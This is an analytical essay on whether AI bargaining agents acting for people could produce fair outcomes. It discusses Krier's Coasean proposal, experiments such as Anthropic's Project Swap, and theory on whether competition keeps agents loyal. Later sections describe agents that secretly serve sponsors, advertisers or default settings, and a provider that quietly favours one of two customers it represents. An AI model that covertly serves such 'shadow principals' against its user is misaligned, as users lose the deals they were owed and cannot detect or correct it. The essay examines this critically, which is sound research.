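# Can AI representatives bargain their way to a fair balance of interests?

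## The proposal and what a fair result would mean

Coasean bargaining by AI, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is a proposal to settle conflicts between people through very large numbers of small, automatic agreements instead of through central decisions. Each person or group (the principal) would have an AI representative that negotiates and makes agreements for them. The best-known version is probably the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Seb Krier, who leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity.

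In one of Krier's cases, the AI representative of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a price for driving down their street. The price is high because the family badly wants to avoid diesel fumes. A delivery truck's AI representative encounters that price while planning a route, and the truck either pays a "clean air fee" to the family and the neighbours or goes another way, whichever is cheaper. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest road to the hospital, everyone's representatives cut her price to zero or below, because they want her to get through. All of this happens without a council banning trucks or anyone making a phone call.

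### Sparks, smoke and the Coase theorem

Diesel fumes are a textbook example of an externality, which is a cost, or sometimes a benefit, that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. Externalities are very common. For this point Krier relies on a 1986 paper by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that externalities are the rule wherever information is imperfect and markets are incomplete.

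The standard remedy used to be a tax or a restraint on whoever did the harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that stopping the harm to one side harms the other side, so that the real task is to avoid the more serious harm. One of his illustrations is a railway whose engines throw sparks into the fields beside the line. His figures, in dollars a year, are these:

| Trains per day | Value of services | Running cost | Crops burnt | Net value |
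|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 150 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Two | 250 | 100 | 120 | 30 |

A railway that does not have to pay for the fires it causes ignores the damage to crops. It runs two trains because they bring a profit of $150, while one would bring $100. But the second train reduces the total value of what everybody produces from $40 to $30.

Now suppose the farmers can negotiate with the railway at no cost. The second train earns the railway $50 and burns $60 of crops, so any payment between $50 and $60 to cancel it leaves both sides better off. In bargaining theory, the fallback is what each party gets without an agreement. Here, the railway would run two profitable trains and the farmers would lose $120 of crops. The surplus is the total gain from reaching an agreement, which here is $10 a year. If the law instead makes the railway pay for fires, the railway cancels the second train without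 being paid to, since $50 of profit does not cover $60 of damages. One train runs under either law, so the law affects only how much money each side ends up with.

George Stigler, later Coase's colleague at the University of Chicago, named this result the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, if rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, private bargaining reaches an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient (in full, Pareto efficient) when no change would benefit someone without harming someone else.

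Economists still disagree about the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions in the literature, many of them inconsistent with one another, and no formal proof that economists generally accept. His corrected version adds the condition that the parties are rational, and it separates two claims. The weaker claim is that the outcome will be efficient whoever starts with the rights. The stronger claim is that the outcome will also be the same whoever starts with them. This requires, roughly, that how much people value the disputed thing doesn't change with their wealth, and that lack of money never stops anyone from bidding what it is worth to them. That is hard to believe when a poor household is bargaining with a large firm. Medema also describes the theorem as a claim about what will happen, with no direct implications for what ought to happen.

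Transaction costs are the costs of making and enforcing a bargain. Coase's list includes finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. A bargain goes ahead only if the parties gain more from it than these costs, and the railway's $10 would not pay for one lawyer's letter.

A factory's smoke may reach thousands of people, and making a separate deal with each of them could easily cost more than the damage from the smoke. Coase thought that in such cases a government may well do better than the market by setting a general rule, such as requiring smoke filters or keeping factories out of certain districts. But a general rule gives bad results in some cases. Coase's example was a motorist who waits at a red light with no car coming the other way. Driving on would save time and hurt nobody, but it doesn't follow that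 the town should stop fining people who run red lights. Coase wanted economists to compare whole arrangements, including doing nothing, and to recognise that each has faults. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs, where he allowed that government action might work better than private negotiation.

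Krier tells the same history more impatiently. Societies relied on planners because bargaining was too hard, and they got clumsy, uniform rules that special interests learned to exploit. If AI representatives make bargaining easy, that reason for the rules goes away.

The inference is sound, but it removes only one reason for general rules, and only to the extent that communication and paperwork are what make bargaining difficult. Faster messages would not stop a neighbour from exaggerating how much the noise bothers her, which can also prevent a deal.

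### What its holders hope for

Much of the proposal's appeal is that it could draw on local knowledge, an idea Krier takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The facts that matter for a decision are spread among the people closest to it, often as habits and hunches they have never written down, and no planner can collect them. An AI representative might take into account preferences too specific for any city council to write into its rules. For example, its principal might tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the commute, or pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity outside peak hours.

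Krier also wants decisions to reflect how much people care. A ban treats a trivial nuisance and a medical danger alike. So does an airline that serves nuts on every flight because it cannot tell a life-threatening allergy from mild discomfort and fears a flood of requests if it makes one exception. In a negotiation, the person with the dangerous allergy could show how strong the need is by what they would give up to have it met. But a bid also depends on how much money people have, so a rich passenger who likes peanuts could outbid a poor passenger who fears for her life. Krier therefore proposes two modes of negotiation, one in which willingness to pay decides and one in which everybody's vote has equal weight, with the choice between them depending on the issue.

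AI representatives could also help people form coalitions. Krier observes that big polluters find it easier to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even where the true social cost is higher, because organising thousands of poor residents takes time and money that they do not have. If the AI representatives of 10,000 residents could form a bloc, which Krier calls a digital union, as soon as a factory proposed to raise its emissions, the residents could name a single collective price. Similarly, a billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access to it.

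All this would happen with no central planner, though Krier would keep the state. Courts would still enforce the contracts, and legislatures would still define property, crime and constitutional rights. He wants the state to stop deciding the details.

Obadia (2026) shares this hope. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, Obadia describes AI agents as "faithful representatives" and writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

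Krier treats the Coase theorem as a benchmark for a world without transaction costs, not a description of reality. He values it because it makes people look for the particular friction that blocks a deal. Critics reply that AI representatives would only move the costs into computing, privacy protection and set-up. Krier accepts that these costs would exist but argues that they would be much smaller. He suggests that work which costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies to compute, though he offers these figures as illustrations and has not measured the costs.

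Krier was even more guarded in the podcast episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, where he talked to the economists Benzell and Fradkin. He told them that the essay was mostly aspirational and that negotiating at scale for very little money was "a big assumption". He could picture AI systems arranging meetings with one another within a couple of years. He thought bargaining over noise would take longer, because local councils would have to adopt the technology and residents would have to come to see it as legitimate.

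### Efficient, fair, safe

Supporters of the proposal tend to praise it for several things at once. Krier, for example, argues that public money for basic AI representatives would make "the whole market run faster, fairer, and vastly more productively". Speed and productivity concern efficiency, while fairness and safety are separate claims, each with its own evidence.

Efficiency has the best theoretical support, since it is what the Coase theorem is about, but it depends on who takes part in the bargaining. Suppose the truck's representative finds the asthmatic child's street too expensive and sends the truck down the next one. If the people there have representatives too, they can also charge for the fumes. If they don't, the deal has moved the externality to people who had no part in it, and the outcome may well be worse than before.

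Benzell and Fradkin pressed Krier on fairness. Benzell pointed out that many people would give up some efficiency for more equality, and asked whether those who could pay for better AI models would take a bigger share. Krier replied that people would still be better off than with no bargaining agents at all. That may be right, and it would matter a good deal to those people, but it doesn't answer Benzell's question, because a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without it while nearly all of the surplus goes to one of them.

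Safety is different again, because some dangers come from people who are unwilling to bargain. Krier says outright that AI representatives can do little to stop someone who means to release a pathogen, for example. He leaves that to the state, along with forbidding deals that create catastrophic risks.

He does claim one safety advantage. A single, centralised AI that goes wrong is a catastrophe, he argues, whereas millions of separate pairs of user and representative are a huge parallel experiment from which people can learn. His account is complicated by a later paper he wrote with Nenad Tomašev and three others, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025). They take seriously the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in groups of coordinating agents, none of them generally intelligent alone, and they say that safety research has concentrated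 too much on single systems. An economy of AI representatives that constantly make deals with one another is such a group, so spreading the work over millions of them changes the safety problem but doesn't remove it.

### Four meanings of "fair"

People who call a bargain fair may have any of four things in mind.

One meaning of a fair result is equal gains, where the parties evenly split the surplus over their fallbacks. Another is equal starting means, where the parties begin with comparable money, rights and AI representatives, and whatever they agree on is fair because the bargaining was fair. Equal say is a more political idea, that everyone affected by a decision should have the same weight in it, rich or poor. The last is the absence of exploitation, where nobody uses another person's desperation or ignorance to get terms that someone with a decent alternative would have refused.

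A deal can be efficient and fail all four. Krier mentions a poor farmer who might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash. In a version with invented figures, permission to send smoke over the farm is worth $50,000 to the factory, and the smoke would cost the farmer $4,000 and a tenant who lives there $500. The factory's AI representative finds out that the farmer has a loan payment due on Friday and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $4,100, which the farmer accepts. The contract also gives the tenant $500, which exactly covers the damage, but nobody consults the tenant.

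The smoke is worth far more to the factory than it costs the farmer and the tenant. The deal leaves neither of them worse off than no deal would, and it is efficient because no change to the outcome would help one of the three without hurting another. But the factory keeps $45,400 of the $45,500 surplus, while the farmer gets $100 and the tenant gets nothing. The factory could have waited a year for a better price, while the farmer could not wait a week, and the loan made such a low offer worth trying. The tenant, who has to breathe the smoke, had no say. A price of $25,000 would have been just as efficient, so proving that the deal is efficient cannot settle whether it was fair to the farmer.

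The four meanings can also conflict with one another. A boatman who charges a drowning man half of what the rescue is worth to the man has split the surplus equally but also exploited him. Two neighbours with the same savings and identical AI representatives may still reach a lopsided deal if one is in more of a hurry. A vote with equal weights can leave the minority with a loss that they would have been paid for in a bargain over money. So a claim that AI representatives will produce fair results is incomplete until somebody says which kind of fairness they mean, and evidence for one kind may not be evidence for the others.

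Krier proposes specific measures for two of the four. For equal starting means, he suggests vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power so that the poor also have competent AI representatives, much as public defenders give poor defendants a lawyer. This would narrow the gap in representation, but the farmer would still have a loan to repay.

He relies on the voting mode to give people equal say, and names the character of a neighbourhood as the sort of thing it should decide. Yet when he discusses a developer who wants to put up an ugly building, he calls the dispute "a simple matter of economics" and has the developer look for the price at which every homeowner would agree. He does not mention tenants in that sentence. This odd slip suggests that even people who believe in the boundary between the two modes will find it hard to maintain.

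He is vaguer about exploitation. He mentions the poor farmer only when discussing starting rights (who is entitled to what before bargaining begins), which he leaves to courts and democratic politics. He proposes no mechanism for equal gains. In the paying mode, the split depends on what the AI representatives can get for their principals.

### What has to go right

A fair result, in any of these senses, depends on a series of conditions, and meeting the later ones cannot make up for failing an earlier one. For example, an even split of the surplus is worth little if the AI representative has misjudged what its principal values.

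An AI representative must first learn what the person it represents wants, including wishes the person has never put into words. It must then stay loyal to that person, even when the company that runs it could earn more by steering them towards a partner's product. How the gains are then divided depends on the rights each side starts with, what each side would have without a deal, and whether one side has a more capable representative.

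Some deals will fail even though both sides would gain from them. Each party has private information that the other cannot check, especially how much an agreement is worth to it, and has reason to misstate it. Parties may also make threats or break promises. Commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action such as refusing any offer below a set amount, can make promises believable, but also threats. In large groups, a party whose consent the others need may hold out for a larger share. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club in which homeowners pool their minimum prices into one offer. Some conflicts are about right and wrong, and offering money to settle them may cause offence.

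Even if all of this works on one street, it also has to work when everyone bargains this way. Shahidi and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that the shape of these markets may depend on whether AI agents operate within single platforms or across them. The arrangement also has to keep working for years, as the gains from each round of deals become people's starting resources for the next.

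## How an AI representative learns what a person wants

An AI representative that misunderstands its principal will bargain for something the principal doesn't want. Krier expects it to build a model of the person through many conversations, adjustable settings and continuous learning. The model would cover the person's preferences, values, finances and circumstances, though he accepts that it would never be perfect. It would also have to cover how the person wants to negotiate. He cites research in which people wanted a negotiating agent to share their tactics and ethical limits, and to protect the reputation they hoped to project. Krier thinks the hardest part in practice will be designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and producing evidence that it is.

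### From an interview to a decision

If a woman who lives above a bar wants an AI representative to deal with the noise, the AI can begin by interviewing her. She will probably say she likes quiet evenings, but she will leave out whatever she takes for granted, which may include very basic facts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's staff, one participant ended up with the same snowboard they already owned, according to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*.

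The representative could watch what she does instead. Krier holds, following Alain Bertaud's writing on urban planning, that much of what people know about their own needs shows only in their choices. But a choice doesn't show the reason behind it. If she goes out every Friday, she may love going out, or she may be getting away from the bar. A representative that assumed she loves going out would sell her quiet Fridays for very little.

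Next, the system has to turn this evidence into a model that covers questions nobody asked her. Krier is optimistic about this step. He cites Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that by his account compresses a handful of preferences into written principles that accurately reconstruct a person's values. But compression keeps the patterns in her choices and tends to drop the exceptions. Where there is little evidence, the model will probably fall back on what similar people want. That suits someone with ordinary tastes, but the proposal is meant to serve people whom general rules fit badly.

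The model of what the person wants then has to be turned into instructions. For Project Deal, Anthropic used each interview to write a custom system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model gets before it starts work. It is easy to write "she prefers quiet after ten" but much harder to write down how strongly she prefers it, which matters because the bar will ask for a price.

Finally, there are cases she never considered. Suppose the bar wants to stay open late for the wake of an old regular. She might waive any payment because she knew him, or she might think a wake is no reason to lose a night's sleep. Two neighbours who gave identical answers in the interview could disagree about this, and their representatives would have to ask them to find out.

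### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much of a person's taste survives these steps. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read. Each person's Claude-powered representative then pitched, haggled and struck deals with the other representatives on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books by how well they matched their interests, so that Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with their representative's.

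The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical representative put about 27 of them in the same order as its principal, compared with 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It may be, but the representative still gets about two comparisons in five wrong. A ranking by general popularity, made without talking to anyone, might also do better than chance, so the conversation may explain only part of the improvement.

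The score also doesn't reflect how bad the errors were. Each pair of books counts equally, whether the reader loves one and loathes the other or can hardly choose between them. If most of the errors were on pairs the reader could hardly choose between, they would matter very little. A ranking also doesn't show how much more a person wants one thing than another. A family may prefer clean air to a quick delivery, but striking a deal with the truck in Krier's example requires knowing whether the difference is worth ten cents or ten dollars to them.

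Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the representatives lacked information about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. Stronger AI may therefore not be enough to solve the problem. A more capable model might ask better questions in the five minutes, but better bargaining can't make up for not knowing that a reader no longer likes crime novels.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. So a person with a weaker model probably can't make up for it with better instructions. But a representative can also negotiate well for something its principal has little use for, such as a book they will never finish.

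Books are probably an easy case, too. People enjoy talking about them, language models have plenty of text about them to draw on, and Anthropic's staff are used to talking to Claude. Few people could describe their tolerance for diesel fumes as well as their taste in books.

### When the wishes are already known

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, ran an experiment that avoids the learning problem. In the final sample, 243 people played an online bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, and the experimenters assigned them a private value for each colour, so there were no wishes to discover. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Each game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much value they gained.

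Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it, so only the Delegate was an AI representative in the full sense. Players could also choose to act without the AI on any turn.

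The researchers measured each group's surplus as a share of the largest surplus possible in that game. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached 53.7%.

| Form of help | Change in group surplus (percentage points) | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all.

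Access to the Delegate seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract calls the group gain significant, and a difference this large would turn up only about 3% of the time if the Delegate had no effect. But this was one of three such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 10%, above the usual 5% threshold.

Players who never let the Delegate make an offer did at least as well as those who did. They averaged 21.8% of the maximum group surplus, against 20.1% for the Delegate's users and 17.9% for players in the groups without AI. If this result holds up, it is reassuring, because it means the AI did not enrich its users at everyone else's expense. But Zhu and colleagues warn that good bargainers may have chosen to bargain for themselves. The non-users' lead over the groups without AI is also not statistically significant after the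 correction.

The researchers attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it about 29% of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. Only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the Coach. This filter probably explains part of the advantage, but it fits the figures badly. Accepted offers made with the Advisor's help created almost as much value per trade as the Delegate's (3.20 units against 3.29), and there were nearly as many of them. Most of the difference came from offers that players wrote without AI help, which were worth 3.11 in the Delegate games and 2.68 in the Advisor games. The researchers describe this as a spillover from the Delegate's good offers, but similarly good offers in the Advisor games had no such effect. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the model took over ten seconds of each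 sixty-second turn, leaving users of the Advisor and the Coach less time to think.

The preference for the Advisor is much clearer than the effect on surplus, and one player who shared it liked having "full control". That is a problem for Krier's proposal, in which AI representatives make a million small payments in the background, too many for anyone to approve one at a time. The experimenters had fixed what each player was supposed to want, so an edit that lowered the player's payoff was a mistake. Outside the laboratory, though, preferring the Advisor looks sensible. When a representative agrees with its principal on only 61% of comparisons, an edit may be the only thing that prevents a bad deal, and it also gives the system new information about the person.

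### Quirks and considered values

Some of the mistakes may have served a purpose, even in the game. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use small, even swaps to show that they are trustworthy, which helps among people who will meet again. The scoring did not reward this.

What a person says she wants, what she chooses and what she would want after thinking it over can all differ. People can say they want something without giving anything up for it, and they often say what sounds good. Choosing does mean giving something up, but people make choices when they are tired, short of money or acting out of habit. Considered values are supposed to survive reflection and better information, but hardly anyone has reflected on most of what an AI representative would bargain over.

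One of Krier's cases shows how a person's stated wish, choice and considered view can differ, although he uses it to make a different point. A health insurer offers a customer a lower premium if she lets her AI representative discourage her from buying sugary food. Suppose she accepts on Sunday and wants a doughnut on Wednesday. Her stated wish was to avoid doughnuts, and her choice is to have one. Her considered view may match either of these, or it may be that one doughnut a week is fine and she only agreed for the discount. Her representative overrules her choice if it gets in the way, and breaks the arrangement she made if it doesn't.

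A second difficulty is that people have biases. Krier mentions the endowment effect, the tendency to demand far more for giving up a right than one would pay to acquire it. He says AI representatives might correct for this, but he leaves open whether people would want them to "debias" negotiations or to represent human quirks faithfully.

Suppose the woman above the bar would pay at most $20 a night for quiet, but would want $60 to give up a right to quiet she already had. Late music earns the bar $40 a night. The night is quiet if she holds the right, because the bar won't pay $60, and the music plays if the bar holds it, because she won't pay $40. With a representative that reproduces this gap between her prices, the outcome depends on who holds the legal right even if negotiating is free, contrary to the stronger version of the Coase theorem.

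A representative that corrected the quirk would use the same value for quiet regardless of who held the right. The music would play if that value were $30 but not if it were $50. She named neither figure, so whoever designed the correction would decide whether she sleeps. Part of the gap might not be a bias, since $20 may be all she can afford.

Correcting her minimum could also cost her money. Suppose she holds the right, late music is worth $80 to the bar, and they settle halfway between her minimum and the bar's maximum. She would get $70 a night if she stuck to her $60 minimum, but only $55 if it were corrected to $30.

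Still, a representative that copied every quirk would carry her bad arithmetic and passing moods into thousands of deals, and the other side's AI could learn to exploit them. The best argument against correcting them is Krier's own complaint that planners cannot know the reasons behind people's choices. A company that decides which of its customers' preferences are errors is in much the same position. A rule consistent with his view would be to correct only mistakes of fact or arithmetic that the principal would admit if she saw them, and to leave her other preferences alone unless she has asked for help resisting them, as the insurance customer did. Under that rule, some deals that a calmer person would have made will fail.

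### Which mistakes come to light

Krier's answer to most of these worries is that the AI representative keeps learning over time, so its picture of the principal should change as the principal does. That is plausible when people notice the mistake, as they would with a second identical snowboard, a dull book, or a delivery truck that starts coming down their street at six in the morning.

Other mistakes go unnoticed. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that participants in Project Deal could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. If a representative turns down a good offer, its principal may never hear about it. If it pays eight dollars when six would have been enough, the principal sees an ordinary price. Someone who got a decent novel in the book swap had no reason to suspect that one they would have loved was also on offer.

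If people complain about bad purchases but never about missed ones, a system that learns from complaints will become too cautious, and its record will look better because it gets fewer complaints. It may also stop producing the evidence that would correct it. If a representative sees that the woman goes out on Fridays and concludes that she doesn't mind noise then, it will keep selling the bar the right to make noise on Fridays. She will keep going out because of the noise, and every week will seem to confirm the conclusion. More time doesn't correct this error, and probably makes it harder to correct.

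Finding such errors requires asking about the deals that didn't happen. Anthropic's ranking test did roughly this, since it exposed disagreements over books that a participant might never have seen in a trade. A representative could also ask its principal every few months to rank some of the offers it had accepted and refused, without saying which were which. Zhu and colleagues propose a "draft-and-hold" queue, where the user would see each planned trade and the reasons for it, and the trade would go ahead unless the user objected. They add that much of the benefit disappears if people feel they have to check everything. With a million small payments in the background, people will check very few, and the company that runs the representative will usually decide which ones they see.

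## Whether competition between providers keeps representatives loyal

The company that runs an AI representative has interests that won't always match those of its users. Krier relies mainly on competition to keep such companies loyal to their users. He compares the rules on a representative to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which forbids a representative to help with fraud or hire a hitman, whatever its user wants. Within the law, each provider sets its own terms and may, for example, refuse topics that could damage its brand. Within both sets of limits, users can tune the representative freely.

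Krier expects competition between providers to be "the primary force" that makes representatives loyal, because users who feel badly served will leave. If switching takes almost no money or effort, he writes, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". He adds that AI models have much weaker network effects than social media, where people stay because their friends do.

Competition can keep representatives loyal only if users can detect disloyalty and switch providers easily, and if at least one other provider doesn't have the same fault.

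Detection is the most doubtful of these. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the advertisers, developers and others whose goals an AI agent may serve alongside its user's. They worry that users will think they alone control the agent and so never look for other influences. Competition probably deals well with faults people can see, such as missed appointments, but people rarely see the deal they might have had. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, participants in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker model got them a worse deal.

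Switching may also be harder than Krier expects. A representative that has spent two years learning what a person wants is more useful to them than a new one that starts with a five-minute interview. Stocker and Lehr expect memory and personalisation to become new ways to lock customers in. They also point out that the better an agent serves people, the more they will depend on it, and the more harm it can do if it turns against them. Krier wants users to have complete control over the profile that a representative builds of them. That would help a great deal if they could take the profile to a rival, but a provider that wants to keep its customers has good reason to make this difficult.

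### When opposite biases cancel

The third requirement has some mathematical support. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) asks whether someone who can only consult biased AI systems might still do as well as with an unbiased one. In its example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. All of them prefer better treatments, other things being equal, but each also favours its sponsor's drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any one of them. But averaging their preferences cancels out the favouritism and leaves only the preference for better treatment.

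In the formal model, a user called Alice chooses an action *a*. How well it turns out depends on the state of the world *y*, which she doesn't know. The providers have some information about *y*. Her utility u(a, y) is between 0 and 1. Each of the *k* providers has its own utility, U₁ to Uₖ, which also depends on what Alice does. Every provider commits in advance to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will answer anything she might say. Alice knows all the rules, talks to the models and then acts.

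The key assumption, which Collina and colleagues call approximate market alignment, is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In words, some weighted mix of the providers' utilities matches Alice's utility to within a small error ε, after adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The set of all possible weighted mixes is the convex hull of the providers' utilities. Nobody needs to know the right weights as long as they exist.

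The theorem closest to Krier's argument concerns a user, Alice, who examines all the providers and then deals only with the one that would serve her best. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can do better by changing only its own rule. Collina and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium Alice's expected utility is at least U* − 2ε, where U* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider.

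Suppose the present outcome is more than 2ε worse for Alice than the ideal one. Any provider could then win her over, and bring about the ideal outcome, by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. Since this is an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so each likes the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. The same must be true of any weighted mix of their utilities. One of those mixes matches Alice's own utility to within ε for each of the two outcomes, so the present outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her, which contradicts the assumption.

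An example with invented figures illustrates the theorem. Alice is choosing between two air purifiers, one made by firm A and the other by firm B. One suits her flat, but she doesn't know which. The right one is worth 0.7 to her and the wrong one 0.3. Two AI providers know the answer, and both care to some extent about serving her well. But firm A pays the first provider a commission, and firm B pays the second. Selling the sponsor's purifier adds 0.3 to a provider's utility, and selling the rival's subtracts 0.3.

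| What Alice buys | Alice | First provider (A pays) | Second provider (B pays) | Average of the providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and A is right | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A, but B is right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B, and B is right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B, but A is right | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the first provider had no competitor, it would recommend A every time. Assuming Alice followed the advice, the provider would average 0.8, compared with 0.7 for honest advice. Alice would average 0.5, which she could get by tossing a coin.

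With two providers, the average of their utilities equals Alice's in every row, so ε is zero and the theorem guarantees her the full 0.7. Suppose she follows the first provider's advice to buy A every time. The second provider then averages only 0.2. It could win her over by giving honest advice, which would bring it 0.7. It might instead try advice that is slightly better than its rival's but still tilted towards B, but then the first provider could outdo it. Whenever Alice gets less than 0.7, the two providers also average less than 0.7, so at least one of them would do better by being honest.

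### A bias that every provider shares

Now suppose that firm A pays both providers. Each averages 0.8 by recommending A every time and 0.7 by being honest, so neither has a reason to be honest, and Alice averages 0.5 again. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted average of identical utilities is the same utility. Adding more providers with the same sponsor wouldn't help either, for the same reason. The error ε is now 0.3, so the theorem guarantees Alice only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is less than she would get by flipping the coin.

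An eleventh provider with money from firm B would restore the full guarantee, even if it had hardly any customers, because the weights don't depend on market share. This is probably the model's most encouraging feature. One competitor with the opposite bias can discipline all the others if users find it and compare its advice with theirs.

But some biases are shared by every provider, so they don't cancel out. Suppose Alice could also open a window and buy nothing. The providers compete over which purifier she buys, but none of them can earn a commission if she doesn't buy one, so every mix of their utilities favours buying. The same may be true of the doctor's AI systems when the best treatment is exercise. Representatives paid by commission could compete fiercely and still make everyone spend too much.

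Collina and colleagues give a second reason to expect that biases will cancel. If every provider tries to match the user's wishes but errs in its own way, the errors should average out. Their formula gives a number of providers that is sufficient when the errors are independent and zero on average. For ten possible actions, ten states of the world, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that number is 415. Fewer might be enough, but the researchers list only six companies that produce such models. Models trained on much the same text are also unlikely to make independent errors.

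The experimental results look better. One experiment used 1,000 ethical scenarios, with a language model on a fixed prompt standing in for the human and 100 "providers" made by rewording that prompt. The best weighted mix of providers had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. For films, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was 71% to 75%. On American opinion surveys, mixes of up to nine language models consistently matched individual people better than the best single model did.

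So useful mixes do seem to exist, but the tests measured average error, while the theorem's stricter condition limits the largest error over every action and state. Rewording a prompt also tends to scatter the errors, which makes them easier to cancel. Results were similar with deliberately different personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, but none of the personas had a financial incentive such as a commission.

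Whether the providers know about one another also matters. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a setting where two defendants in three are guilty. The two lawyers' biases cancel exactly. But if each lawyer plans as though the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor has no reason to reveal anything, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then reaches the right verdict in two cases out of three, the same as if she convicted everybody. Asking several biased systems for advice may therefore help a user very little unless the systems' makers respond to one another.

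The researchers also prove versions for a user who consults all the providers at once. One requires that a perfectly aligned provider could teach her the best action given everything that she and the providers know. Another requires only approximate learning, but she has to report her beliefs honestly in every round, and her own information must become less useful once she has the providers'. It also allows her to pick better actions more often without always picking the best. The guarantee in that version is very loose. With ten actions and no misalignment, it takes more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation to guarantee her a result within 0.4 of the best possible. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but experiments would have to show that.

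Two larger gaps separate these theorems from Krier's proposal. First, the model assumes that Alice knows every provider's conversation rule and draws the right conclusions from it. It therefore assumes that users can detect disloyalty, which is the part of Krier's argument most in doubt. Second, the theorems are about advice to a single user, who then acts for herself. When Alice bargains with the bar downstairs, the two parties' interests conflict, so there is no single utility for the mix to match. Even if both sides had perfectly loyal representatives, that loyalty would not determine how to divide the surplus.

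### Who else the provider serves

The commissions in the example have many real counterparts. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), lists referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing among the arrangements that could influence an agent's choices. Its main example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, an agent that draws on a user's whole shopping history. Amazon has reasons to steer buyers towards its own products and its advertising partners. Genasci Smith and colleagues offer no evidence that it does so through the agent, but they note that users don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

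Advertising could make this worse. Advertisers pay for much of the web because people look at it. Stocker and Lehr suggest that if AI agents browse in people's place, companies may move their advertising budgets to AI developers and pay for influence over what the agents choose.

A provider can also serve both sides of a deal. Claude represented everybody in Anthropic's two trading experiments, and a popular commercial provider would often be in the same position. Suppose the woman above the bar would accept as little as $60 a night for the noise, the bar would pay up to $80, and one company runs both representatives. The company knows both figures, so it could close the deal immediately, without bluffing or risk of breakdown. But it could also choose any price in that range, and it could favor the bar, which may be the more valuable customer. If the woman were paid $62, she would have no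 way of knowing that $78 was possible. The company could do this without the representatives colluding, because it can see both accounts.

Default settings can divide a representative's loyalty without anyone paying for it. They determine which shops it searches first, how much it may spend without asking and how quickly it accepts an offer, and most users will probably never change them. Stocker and Lehr observe that people with ready-made commercial agents can do little more than reword their instructions, while those with skill and money can build or adapt their own. The least sophisticated users are therefore the most exposed to defaults that suit the provider.

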